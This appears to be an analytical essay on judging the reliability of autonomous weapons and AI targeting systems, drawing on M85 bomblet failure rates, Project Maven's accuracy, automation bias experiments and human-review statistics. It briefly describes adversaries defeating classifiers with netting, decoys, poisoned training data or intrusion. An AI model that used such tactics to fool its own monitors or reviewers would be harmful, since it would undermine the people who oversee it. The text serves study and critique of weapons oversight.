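If reliability depends on the setting, someone can defend a bad weapon by choosing a setting where it works well. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus would make no mistakes in a desert where enemy tanks are the only vehicles. After any accident elsewhere, the manufacturer could say that the army had used it in the wrong conditions, so no failure would ever count against the weapon.

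Wood replies that a system's limitations do not justify or excuse breaking the law, but show combatants where and when they may not use it. On this view, an army that finds one good setting for a weapon may use it only in that setting, and must still keep the tank-hunter out of towns. Some weapons deserve this restricted approval. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a talk at a Red Cross conference, Kate Conroy (2024) said that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and gave the close-in systems that shoot down missiles as an example.

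The reply works as long as somebody fixes the setting before the weapon is used and somebody else can check it. Wood leaves much of this to the combatants who want to use the weapon. He asks whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", but Conroy thinks the answer is likely to be subjective and to vary with the organisation and its military objectives. She also doubts that a focus on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes. In her view, people in the loop carefully planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current conflicts, using limited AI that did exactly what they asked.

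Wood also lets the acceptable risk rise with the importance of the mission. He gives the example of the bridge at Remagen, which the Allies needed intact to move troops quickly across the Rhine in 1945. Failure there could have affected the whole campaign, so he thinks the mission could have justified less precise weapons. The law of war already allows this kind of flexibility, since it weighs civilian harm against military advantage. But a commander who is determined to use a poor weapon can now approve it by describing either the setting as favourable or the mission as vital.

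Another of Wood's examples shows how bad a device could be and still pass. An enemy command centre stands beside an office building in a city, and five to ten civilians usually work inside the centre. Wood assumes that destroying the centre would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attackers could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the centre, or send a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians.

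On those numbers the drone would wrongly attack at least three in ten of the civilians it encountered, and it would surely fail any identification test if judged alone. Wood concludes that the attackers would still be legally obliged to choose it over the bomb because it would kill fewer civilians, unless they urgently needed it elsewhere.

One may object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that in both cases a person has directed a weapon at the command centre, and that the drone is not an agent that could attack anyone. Whether he is right depends partly on whether the law treats the whole mission as one attack or each shot as a separate one. But Wood can prefer the drone to the bomb only because he assumes the attackers know roughly how often the drone mistakes mops for rifles, which they could learn only by testing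 the device.

### When the weapon changes hands

An embedded assessment applies to particular users, but weapons often end up with others. Governments export them and enemies capture them. Even within one army, the crew that took part in the trials may have moved on by the time the weapon reaches the front.

Conroy lists Ukraine, Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar as places where combatants have adapted commercial drones with AI. She points out that wealthy armed forces have more control over their supply chains and data networks, while poorer ones depend on whatever they can get from allies or commercial suppliers. A drone that is reliable for an army with fresh maps and live intelligence may be much less reliable for an army without them.

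Wood could say that this is why one should ask about user Y, since a score for the device alone might have hidden the problem. If an exporter shows a buyer results from its own army, the buyer should reply that those results don't apply to the buyer's crews and carry out a new assessment.

That is a good answer for a conscientious buyer, but a militia that captures a crate of drones is unlikely to assess anything. The limits built into the device then matter most, because they are the only original safeguards left. A drone that shuts down after an hour is less dangerous to people nearby than one that relied on its crew to recall it, provided the militia cannot alter the software.

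Lundgren and Wood cite a distinction from the philosophy of technology between an artefact's proper function, which its designer intended, and its accidental functions, which users give it. An assessment for the intended task and crew may reveal very little about the accidental functions a captured weapon could acquire. A government deciding whether to build or export a weapon therefore has reason to consider how it would behave with the least careful users likely to get hold of it.

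### Who gets the blame

Wood blames negligent users when a predictable missile strikes a civilian radar. This may place too little blame on other people. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems, and their media coverage. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to an event description from EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation. The Jerusalem Post applies the term to war, where the soldier in the field, as the last person in the chain, could take the blame for everyone else.

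Suppose a soldier launches an anti-radiation missile after half a day of training. Her map from headquarters is a month out of date, and the manufacturer's manual doesn't mention civilian radars. The missile destroys the radar of a working airport. If investigators reason that the missile was predictable and so its user must have been negligent, they will blame the soldier and overlook headquarters and the manufacturer.

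An embedded assessment doesn't have to lead to this result. If it covers the training, map and manual as well as the missile, it can help investigators find out who was responsible for each. An earlier test of the missile alone would also help the soldier, because it could show that the manufacturer knew about the problem. She is most at risk if examiners approve the system assuming that its users will be competent, and nobody has to make sure that they are.

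Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, is more confident that people can assign blame correctly. He rejects Robert Sparrow's claim that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and he argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is at fault. But Schieman is answering Sparrow's claim, whereas Elish's concern is that people blame the wrong person. Even if he is right that blame can be assigned, an army could still blame the most junior person involved.

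The Lieber Institute proposal might reduce that risk. If commanders had to record who chose the program and who classified each area, the soldier could show that she had stayed within the limits they set. The Jerusalem Post argues that commanders should not be blamed for mistakes they could neither foresee nor prevent, so they might have a defence too. The records would help the soldier little, though, if the officers who drew the map also ran the investigation.

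## What can tests of the device alone establish?

Judging an autonomous weapon's reliability requires measuring what the device can do, even when the judgment also covers its users and setting. Engineers fire the weapon on a range, or run recorded images through its targeting software, and count the failures. They need many trials to show that it rarely fails, and even then the results may be a poor guide to how it will perform on a battlefield that differs from the test conditions.

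### How many trials are enough

Suppose an army wants to show that an interceptor works at least 99 percent of the time. It fires ten, and all ten work. This is weak evidence, because an interceptor that worked only 90 percent of the time would still pass all ten trials about one time in three.

To find how long a run of successes the army needs, let *R* be the reliability it wants to show and *n* the number of trials. If the true reliability were exactly *R* and the trials were independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be *R*ⁿ. The army wants this chance to be small, so that a weapon no better than *R* would rarely pass by luck. For a confidence level *C*, it sets *R*ⁿ = 1 − *C* and takes logarithms of both sides:

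*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

To show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, the army needs 299 trials without a failure. To show 99.9 percent, it needs 2,995. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of an artillery bomblet, gives the same numbers and extends the calculation to tests with failures. To show 99 percent reliability, the army needs 473 trials if one fails and 628 if two fail.

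The 95 percent figure means that a weapon that works 99 percent of the time or less would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a weapon which has passed works more than 99 percent of the time may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable such weapons usually are.

The army should decide in advance how many failures it will allow. King and colleagues suggest that testers who see a failure can extend the test from 299 trials to 473, but this gives a poor weapon a second chance to pass. A weapon that works exactly 99 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the army extends the test after a single failure, the weapon's total chance of passing rises to about 7.6 percent. The test can also reject good weapons. A weapon that works 99.5 percent of the time fails half as often as the army permits, but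 it would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time.

Few armies will fire 299 expensive missiles to check one claim. Software trials cost much less because engineers can run thousands of recorded images overnight. But the formula applies only to independent trials. If the software always gives the same answer to the same image, running one image 299 times counts as one trial. Running 299 frames from one video of one truck is not much better.

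The formula also assumes that testers draw their trials from the conditions of use. If every trial takes place at noon in dry weather, 299 successes are evidence of reliability only in those conditions, and further trials at noon will not show how reliable the device is at night.

### Few targets or many

Precision depends on how common lawful targets are, so the false-positive rate engineers have to demonstrate depends on where a commander will use the weapon. Suppose a classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, finds 95 percent of targets and has a false-positive rate of 2 percent. A commander sends it to two areas with 1,000 objects in each.

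| | 20 targets among 1,000 objects | 900 targets among 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 19 | 855 |
| Non-targets flagged | about 20 | 2 |
| Precision | about 49% | about 99.8% |
| False-positive rate that would give 95% precision | about 0.1% | 45% |

To raise the device's precision to 95 percent in the first area, engineers would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent. By the formula above, they could demonstrate this only by testing the software on almost 3,000 different non-targets without a single mistake. In the second area, the same device could reach 95 percent precision with a false-positive rate of 45 percent. But it would then flag 45 of the 100 protected objects as targets, so high precision does not mean that the few civilians who live among many targets are safe.

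Published results are often less informative than this because they give only "accuracy", the share of objects that the software classifies correctly. In the first area, software that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, a paper on certifying US Navy weapons, Nagy and Miller (2021) think a classifier with 90 percent success is good enough for recommending shoes, but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. That seems right, but they then treat the other 10 percent as the likelihood that the weapon picks a church or hospital. The figure does not support this, because it doesn't show how many of the errors are launchers the software missed and how many are churches or hospitals it mistook for launchers.

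### A bomblet that failed one time in a hundred

The M85 does not select targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is still a useful example because investigators counted its failures both on a test range and after a war.

One Israeli bomblet weighs about 300 grams. One type of artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin arms the bomblets, and each has a fuze that detonates it on landing. If the fuze fails, a self-destruct mechanism is supposed to set the bomblet off. A bomblet that still does not explode is a dud, and it may kill whoever picks it up later.

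Many of the states that owned the M85 bomblet claimed that fewer than 1 percent became duds. When the British Army fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent. Later tests found higher rates: 2.3 percent in a British trial in 2005 and 2.04 percent in a Norwegian test. In a larger Norwegian trial in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets, or 1.11 percent, failed to explode.

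Even this trial was too small to settle whether the true rate was above or below 1 percent. If the rate were exactly 1 percent and each bomblet failed independently, about one in six trials of this size would leave 104 or more duds. But the 49 bomblets in a shell share the same spin and release, so their failures are not fully independent, and 9,408 bomblets from 192 shells are weaker evidence than 9,408 independent bomblets would be.

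Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon in 2006. King and colleagues examined six of the places where it had landed, and a clearance team searched both the surface and the soil below at four of them. Israel had not released its firing records, so King and colleagues worked out the number of shells from the debris. They could establish the dud rate at three sites. It was at least 9.6 percent at one and 11.5 and 12.2 percent at the others. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including those would have raised the rates.

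These sites were not a random sample. Clearance teams had reported them because they contained duds, so strikes in which every bomblet exploded would have been left out. This could inflate the failure rate, but probably not by enough to explain the result. A rate of 10 percent means roughly five duds per shell. If bomblets failed independently 1 percent of the time, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more. At another site, a different organisation estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 percent after a limited search and expected a fuller search to find more duds.

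Part of the explanation is that the Norwegian range is a flat field of hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets in the trial therefore needed their self-destruct mechanism, and 9 of those mechanisms failed. If one in five impact fuzes failed on soft ground, and the self-destruct mechanisms kept failing at the rate seen in the trial, about 5 percent of the bomblets would remain as armed duds.

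The gun also affects the result, because a larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster and can damage the fuzes. In the Norwegian trial, the dud rate was 0.92 percent with the smaller charge and 1.47 percent with the larger one. Some British, Israeli, German and Swiss guns can fire an even larger charge.

Soft ground cannot explain most of the gap in Lebanon, however. The study describes the ground there as mostly hard and lightly vegetated, and the gun crews as professionals under little stress. The Israeli bomblets were several years older than the Norwegian ones, and many of the duds had mechanical damage. Several causes probably combined, and nobody could have predicted their joint effect from the Norwegian figure.

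The failure rate also depended on the definition of failure. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counts only duds whose fuzes have armed. In the Norwegian trial, 9 of the 104 duds were armed, so the rate was 1.1 percent for all duds and 0.1 percent for armed duds alone. Norwegian researchers then put 93 unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded.

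A test figure can also change how people use a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85.

When states negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, some wanted to ban only bomblets that lacked self-destruct mechanisms or exceeded a fixed failure rate, such as 1 percent. In a study published by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, King and colleagues objected that nobody could reliably check whether a weapon met such a limit. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the treaty did not exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms.

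Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) reports that Lithuania has left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it disputes renewed claims that newer safety mechanisms have solved the problem of unexploded bomblets. According to the report, even a true failure rate of 1 percent would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, because so many bomblets were used. Similarly, if an army launched hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones, even a low failure rate would mean many failures.

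### Deserts and snow

Software that learns from examples can fail in ways that a mechanical fuze cannot. Software trained to recognise tanks in images, for example, learns whatever patterns separate the tanks from everything else. If nearly all the tanks in those images stand on sand, the patterns may include the colour of the ground or the look of a shadow on it. Testing with more images of the same desert will not expose this, because the misleading patterns still work there.

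Some of the few publicly available figures come from Project Maven, a US military programme that finds objects in drone and satellite images. People decide whether to attack the targets Maven suggests, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But its software performs a recognition task that many autonomous weapons would have to perform without human help.

The US military first sent Maven to a war zone in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that Maven was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes a February 2024 Bloomberg report, which said that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven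 did worse outside deserts, where much of its training data came from.

The 80 and 60 percent figures may come from different tasks and images, so they don't show that the software deteriorated. Neither figure separates missed targets from false alarms, and both are too old to show how well current software performs. Public measurements of newer military recognition software in unfamiliar conditions are hard to find.

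Ukraine was one such unfamiliar setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A person can infer that a tank without a turret is a wrecked tank, but a classifier trained on the outline of intact tanks may not recognise it. Gathering better examples is slow, since training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

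In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and reached a similar view. They describe recognition software as "brittle", meaning that it may fail at tasks only slightly different from those it was trained on. The review covers arguments and surveys more than measurements, so it supports the explanation but does not show how large the drop usually is.

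Demonstrations are weaker evidence than any of these tests. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. By the sample-size formula, one success shows with 95 percent confidence only that the program works more than 5 percent of the time.

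Recognition software can also meet the standard of its test in an attack that kills civilians. In October 2019, during the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the vehicle was carrying farm labourers home from work. Two of them died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Testers would score the detection as correct because there was a vehicle, but a test of vehicle detection does not measure whether the occupants are civilians.

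### Opponents who choose the conditions

Unlike snow, an enemy may deliberately look for a classifier's weaknesses. Suppose a classifier misses 5 percent of the tanks in a trial, and all the missed tanks are under one kind of netting. The 5 percent figure then reflects how common that netting was in the trial. An enemy who discovers the weakness will put the netting over every tank, and the classifier may miss nearly all of them.

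Deception can also produce false positives. An army might build plywood tanks with small heaters inside to draw fire away from the real ones. Attacking these decoys wastes weapons, and may also kill civilians if the decoys stand beside a road. Nagy and Miller add that an adversary might sabotage the system by tampering with its training data or breaking into it.

Testers can imitate an opponent by asking a separate team to fool the weapon. This helps them find and fix weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, which will depend on which tricks the enemy finds and how often they use them. A weapon that resists 50 known tricks may still fail every time against a new one.

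### Updates and learning

A test result applies to the software version that engineers tested, so an army that changes its software every month needs new evidence every month. Running the new version on old test images takes little effort and will show whether it fails on any that the previous version handled correctly. But if engineers keep using those images to correct the software, good results on them become weaker evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

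The software on the weapon may also differ from the copy tested in the laboratory. Nagy and Miller describe a hypothetical case in which a ship's crew has to load new training data onto a weapon already on board. The connection to shore keeps dropping, and because the checks for a complete file have been lost, the crew wrongly believes the download has worked. The weapon may now malfunction, and nobody on the ship can find out whether it will.

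The difficulty is greatest with software that keeps learning after deployment, which Lundgren and Wood would ban partly because nobody could test it adequately. The researcher Ayeza Areej points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that an enemy can also feed such software misleading experience.

Such learning also undermines the statistics. Two drones may leave the factory with identical software, but after one spends a week over a city and the other a week over a forest, their software is no longer the same. Engineers who ran 299 trials on one would learn little about the other. Armies could avoid this by sending the combat data home, retraining the software there and testing it before they install it on every drone. Areej treats recent attacks by AI-guided drones in Ukraine as evidence that people are handing over parts of targeting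 to AI, and she sees weapons that learn in use as the next problem. She does not claim that any weapon has yet learned in battle.

### What device tests do settle

It takes far fewer trials to detect an unreliable weapon than to certify a reliable one. A weapon that fails one time in five has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 14 trials without a failure, so an army can expose it in an afternoon. Test conditions also matter less when the result is bad. If a drone confuses buses with tanks in clear weather on an open range, there is seldom reason to expect it to do better in smoke.

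Norway acted on a result of this kind. In May 2006, it suspended its use of cluster munitions until it could test them. According to a Human Rights Watch timeline, it extended the suspension in November until states adopted a treaty, after the M85's failure rate slightly exceeded the national limit of 1 percent. The trial removed the grounds for claiming that the true failure rate was below 1 percent, though it did not prove that the rate was above it.

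Tests of the device also allow fair comparisons, because engineers can put two versions through the same trials. The version that fails less often in trials may also fail less often in combat, even if the failure rates differ from those in the trials. In Lebanon, the M85 bomblet left far more duds than its tests had suggested but still failed less often than older American bomblets, though its self-destruct mechanism may not have been the reason. A ranking can reverse when conditions change. One rifle might jam less than its rival in forests but more in deserts, so engineers should compare weapons in each setting where the army expects to use them.

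When many versions are tested at once, the best score tends to overstate how reliable the winner is. In 2021 and 2022, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's developers reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If 1,500 algorithms all truly recognised 60 percent of vehicles, and each were tested on its own set of 100 images, the best would probably score about 75 percent by luck alone. An army that picks the winner should therefore test it again on new images before relying on its score.

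A device test can also establish a limit that no crew can overcome. If a missile's motor ignites only 70 percent of the time, the missile cannot succeed more often than that, however skilled its crew. Likewise, if an operator sees only what the software flags, and the software finds 60 percent of the enemy's launchers, the operator cannot approve an attack on the rest. A crew may reject false positives, however, or keep the weapon away from places with many civilians, so a poor false-positive rate rules out some uses of a weapon but not necessarily all of them. Governments also test weapons with typical users under realistic combat conditions to find out how crews manage in practice.

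Engineers can supplement tests of ordinary software by inspecting the code. Nagy and Miller consider this impractical for machine learning, because the calculations are often too complex for anyone to work out how the software reached an answer. Navy safety rules nevertheless require a rigorous code check for any function rated as critical, and the rating depends partly on whether the function runs without human intervention. Nagy and Miller therefore propose giving a person a role in the function, such as checking the software's choice or being able to abort the mission, so that the function gets a lower rating and no longer needs the code check. In effect, certifiers who cannot verify the software would rely on the operator, but testing the device alone cannot establish how many of the software's mistakes the operator will catch.

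## Does adding a human make the system more reliable?

A human reviewer makes a targeting system more precise only if she approves a larger share of its correct detections than of its false alarms. In the earlier example of an area with few targets, the software flags 19 real targets and about 20 objects that are not lawful targets, so without a reviewer about half of the attacks would be wrong.

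Suppose a person must now approve each attack. A reviewer who judges every image for herself might approve 95 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the false alarms. A reviewer who mostly defers to the software might approve 99 percent of the real targets and 80 percent of the false alarms.

| | Real targets approved | False alarms approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19 | about 20 | about 49% |
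| Independent reviewer | about 18 | about 2 | about 90% |
| Deferring reviewer | about 19 | about 16 | about 55% |

The independent reviewer prevents about 18 wrongful attacks and gives up one real target. The deferring reviewer prevents only about four.

Let *a* be the share of real targets that the reviewer approves and *b* the share of false alarms. The odds that an approved object is a real target are the odds before the review multiplied by *a*/*b*. This ratio is 9.5 for the independent reviewer and about 1.2 for the deferring one. If *a* and *b* are equal, the review does not change precision, whether the reviewer approves everything or decides by coin toss.

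### Mistakes that fool both

The independent reviewer's 10 percent applies to civilian objects that the software has already mistaken for targets, so an army that tests her on ordinary civilian vehicles may get a misleadingly good result.

Suppose the area contains 980 civilian vehicles and she would misjudge 98 of them, or 10 percent. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, she will approve about 2 of the 20 false alarms. But if she and the software both misjudge long vehicles under tarpaulins, all 20 could be among her 98 errors. She would then approve every false alarm, and precision would stay at 49 percent, even though her error rate on all civilian vehicles would still be 10 percent.

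Research on face recognition suggests that people and machines share some mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), volunteers looked at pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers had not seen the software's decisions, so they could not defer to it. They could catch false matches, but were less likely to when the software was set to require a closer resemblance, probably because a strict setting removes the mistakes that are easy to spot and leaves the most convincing lookalikes. They were also better at catching false matches from some algorithms than from others, so two programs with the same false-positive rate may not be equally easy to check.

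An army could face the same trade-off with vehicles as with these faces. If it makes its software more cautious, the reviewer will see fewer false alarms, but each one may be harder to recognise. She is more likely to catch them if she has evidence the software lacks, such as a call from a unit near the vehicle or a list of the hospital's ambulances, than if she only looks again at the same blurred picture.

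### Awareness, time and a means to intervene

The ICRC's three conditions for supervising an autonomous weapon (awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means to intervene) can be hard to meet. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research uses a standard division of awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Her example is a commander who notices an enemy aircraft, works out how it affects his objectives and foresees where it will attack. The supervisor of a drone also has to foresee what the drone will do. If she sees people carry a stretcher out of a truck but doesn't realise that the drone is about to dive on the truck, she will not stop the attack.

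In an experiment on time pressure, 18 participants classified objects as hostile or non-hostile in two-minute rounds. According to *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the results fitted a simple model fairly well. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object and so can classify ten in a round, while the system classifies the rest at random.

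Suppose that the 39 flags in the earlier example all arrive within two minutes, and the independent reviewer can check only ten of them. If engineers have set the weapon to attack unless she stops it, it attacks the other 29 unchecked. Precision is then about 55 percent, the same as with the deferring reviewer, even though she is alert and judges for herself. If the weapon needs her approval, precision stays near 90 percent, but she approves only about 5 of the 19 real targets. A commander under attack may not accept missing so many targets, and might be tempted to let the weapon fire without approval.

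The means to intervene can also fail, for instance when an enemy jams the communication link. The ICRC warns that even when the link works, taking over suddenly can be more dangerous than waiting. For example, a pilot who switches off the autopilot without knowing the state of the aircraft may crash it. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time before an attack. This would be feasible for a drone that circles over a road, but much less so for an interceptor that has seconds to stop a missile.

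The ICRC does not think meeting all three conditions guarantees control. In 2003, crews supervising Patriot air-defence missiles could intervene, yet they shot down friendly aircraft. A supervisor may trust the machine too much, or come to treat it as a legitimate authority and shift moral responsibility for the decision onto it.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead to two kinds of error. A soldier commits an error of commission if she approves an attack on a bus because the software labeled it a troop carrier. She commits an error of omission if she ignores a rocket launcher in plain view because the software didn't flag it.

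Better software can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more such errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that engineers halve the false alarms from 20 to 10. If the reviewer relaxes and approves 40 percent of them instead of 10 percent, the system will attack four civilian objects instead of two.

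A reviewer may relax when the software is almost always right. In the area with 900 targets among 1,000 objects, the software flags 855 real targets and only 2 other objects. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.8 percent of the time, so she rarely sees a reason to look harder. Puscas notes that people cannot stay constantly attentive in a mostly passive role. They also lose skills they no longer use, so they may be least able to take over when a system fails after working well for years.

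The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. Researchers cite the same 1988 accident, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, as an example of both problems. Puscas blames a confusing display and the crew's overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, which they failed to challenge. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling crews to trust their machines less would help if Puscas is right, but might do harm if Kahn and colleagues are.

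The interface between operator and weapon, including its screens and controls, affects both problems. Operators need to see what the weapon is doing, predict what it will do and be able to redirect it. Puscas warns that a simple interface is not necessarily a clear one, because it may hide complexity that the operator has to understand. She also reports proposals to keep operators alert by having them search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, though one expert she interviewed thought the real solution was to give them meaningful work.

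### Aircraft, cadets and robots

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how often people change their minds when an AI disagrees with them about a military target. In the experiment, about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

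Respondents switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

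But switching is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Respondents got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so those who were told the system had undergone extensive testing had good reason to listen to it.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates from a statistical model were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

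The cadets noticed more of the bad advice than the public did, and the difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, which were much higher among the cadets (77 percent correct, against 52 percent for the public). Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but they did not test this. The public had also answered three years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot.

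Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how much they distrusted the AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. For cadets, it covers 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of advice per round). If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept her answer would count as having rejected it. The rates of automation bias may similarly be too low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake could not be counted as switching to it.

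In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer of flagged targets usually sees the machine's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend, so she may defer to the machine more often than the cadets did.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. A robot then disagreed with some of their choices at random, and participants reversed their judgements. Random disagreement carries no information, so a participant who is right 70 percent of the time will be right in only about 30 percent of the cases where she reverses her judgement.

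People seem warier when a machine gives them moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts, and someone who defers to a machine may sincerely believe that she made up her own mind.

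### The team against its better member

Armies could also ask whether a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them on civilian tasks. It reported the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

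On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one study, adding a human to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate and the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

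Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which draws on 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values may contain errors.

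In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the case for control before launch, in which a commander chooses the place and time and the weapon finds the target. The commander then contributes knowledge the weapon lacks instead of repeating its work.

These averages are not a good reason for an army to remove its reviewers. Many of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which gives a missed target and a wrongful attack equal weight. In the area with 900 targets, the software alone makes 47 mistakes: 45 missed targets and 2 false alarms. If the independent reviewer checks its flags, the total rises to about 88 mistakes because she rejects some real targets. But the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from 2 to 0.2, so the team is much safer for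 civilians than the software alone, despite its lower overall accuracy.

In September 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment comparing people with AI tools on military planning. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those were valid. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) points out that the 97 percent figure comes from the best of several tools, and that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario.

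The experiment did not test whether a human check improves the AI's plans. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5 percent of the good plans and half of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, she would discard about five good ones to stop one or two bad ones. This may be worthwhile if a bad plan kills a friendly crew, but she also has to keep up with the AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Someone reviewing one program's solutions as they appeared would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

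### Lavender

Armed forces already use AI that recommends targets for people to approve. Lavender, a program used by the Israeli military in Gaza, marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not attack anyone and a person has to authorise each strike. But it shows how little requiring human approval might add to a system's reliability.

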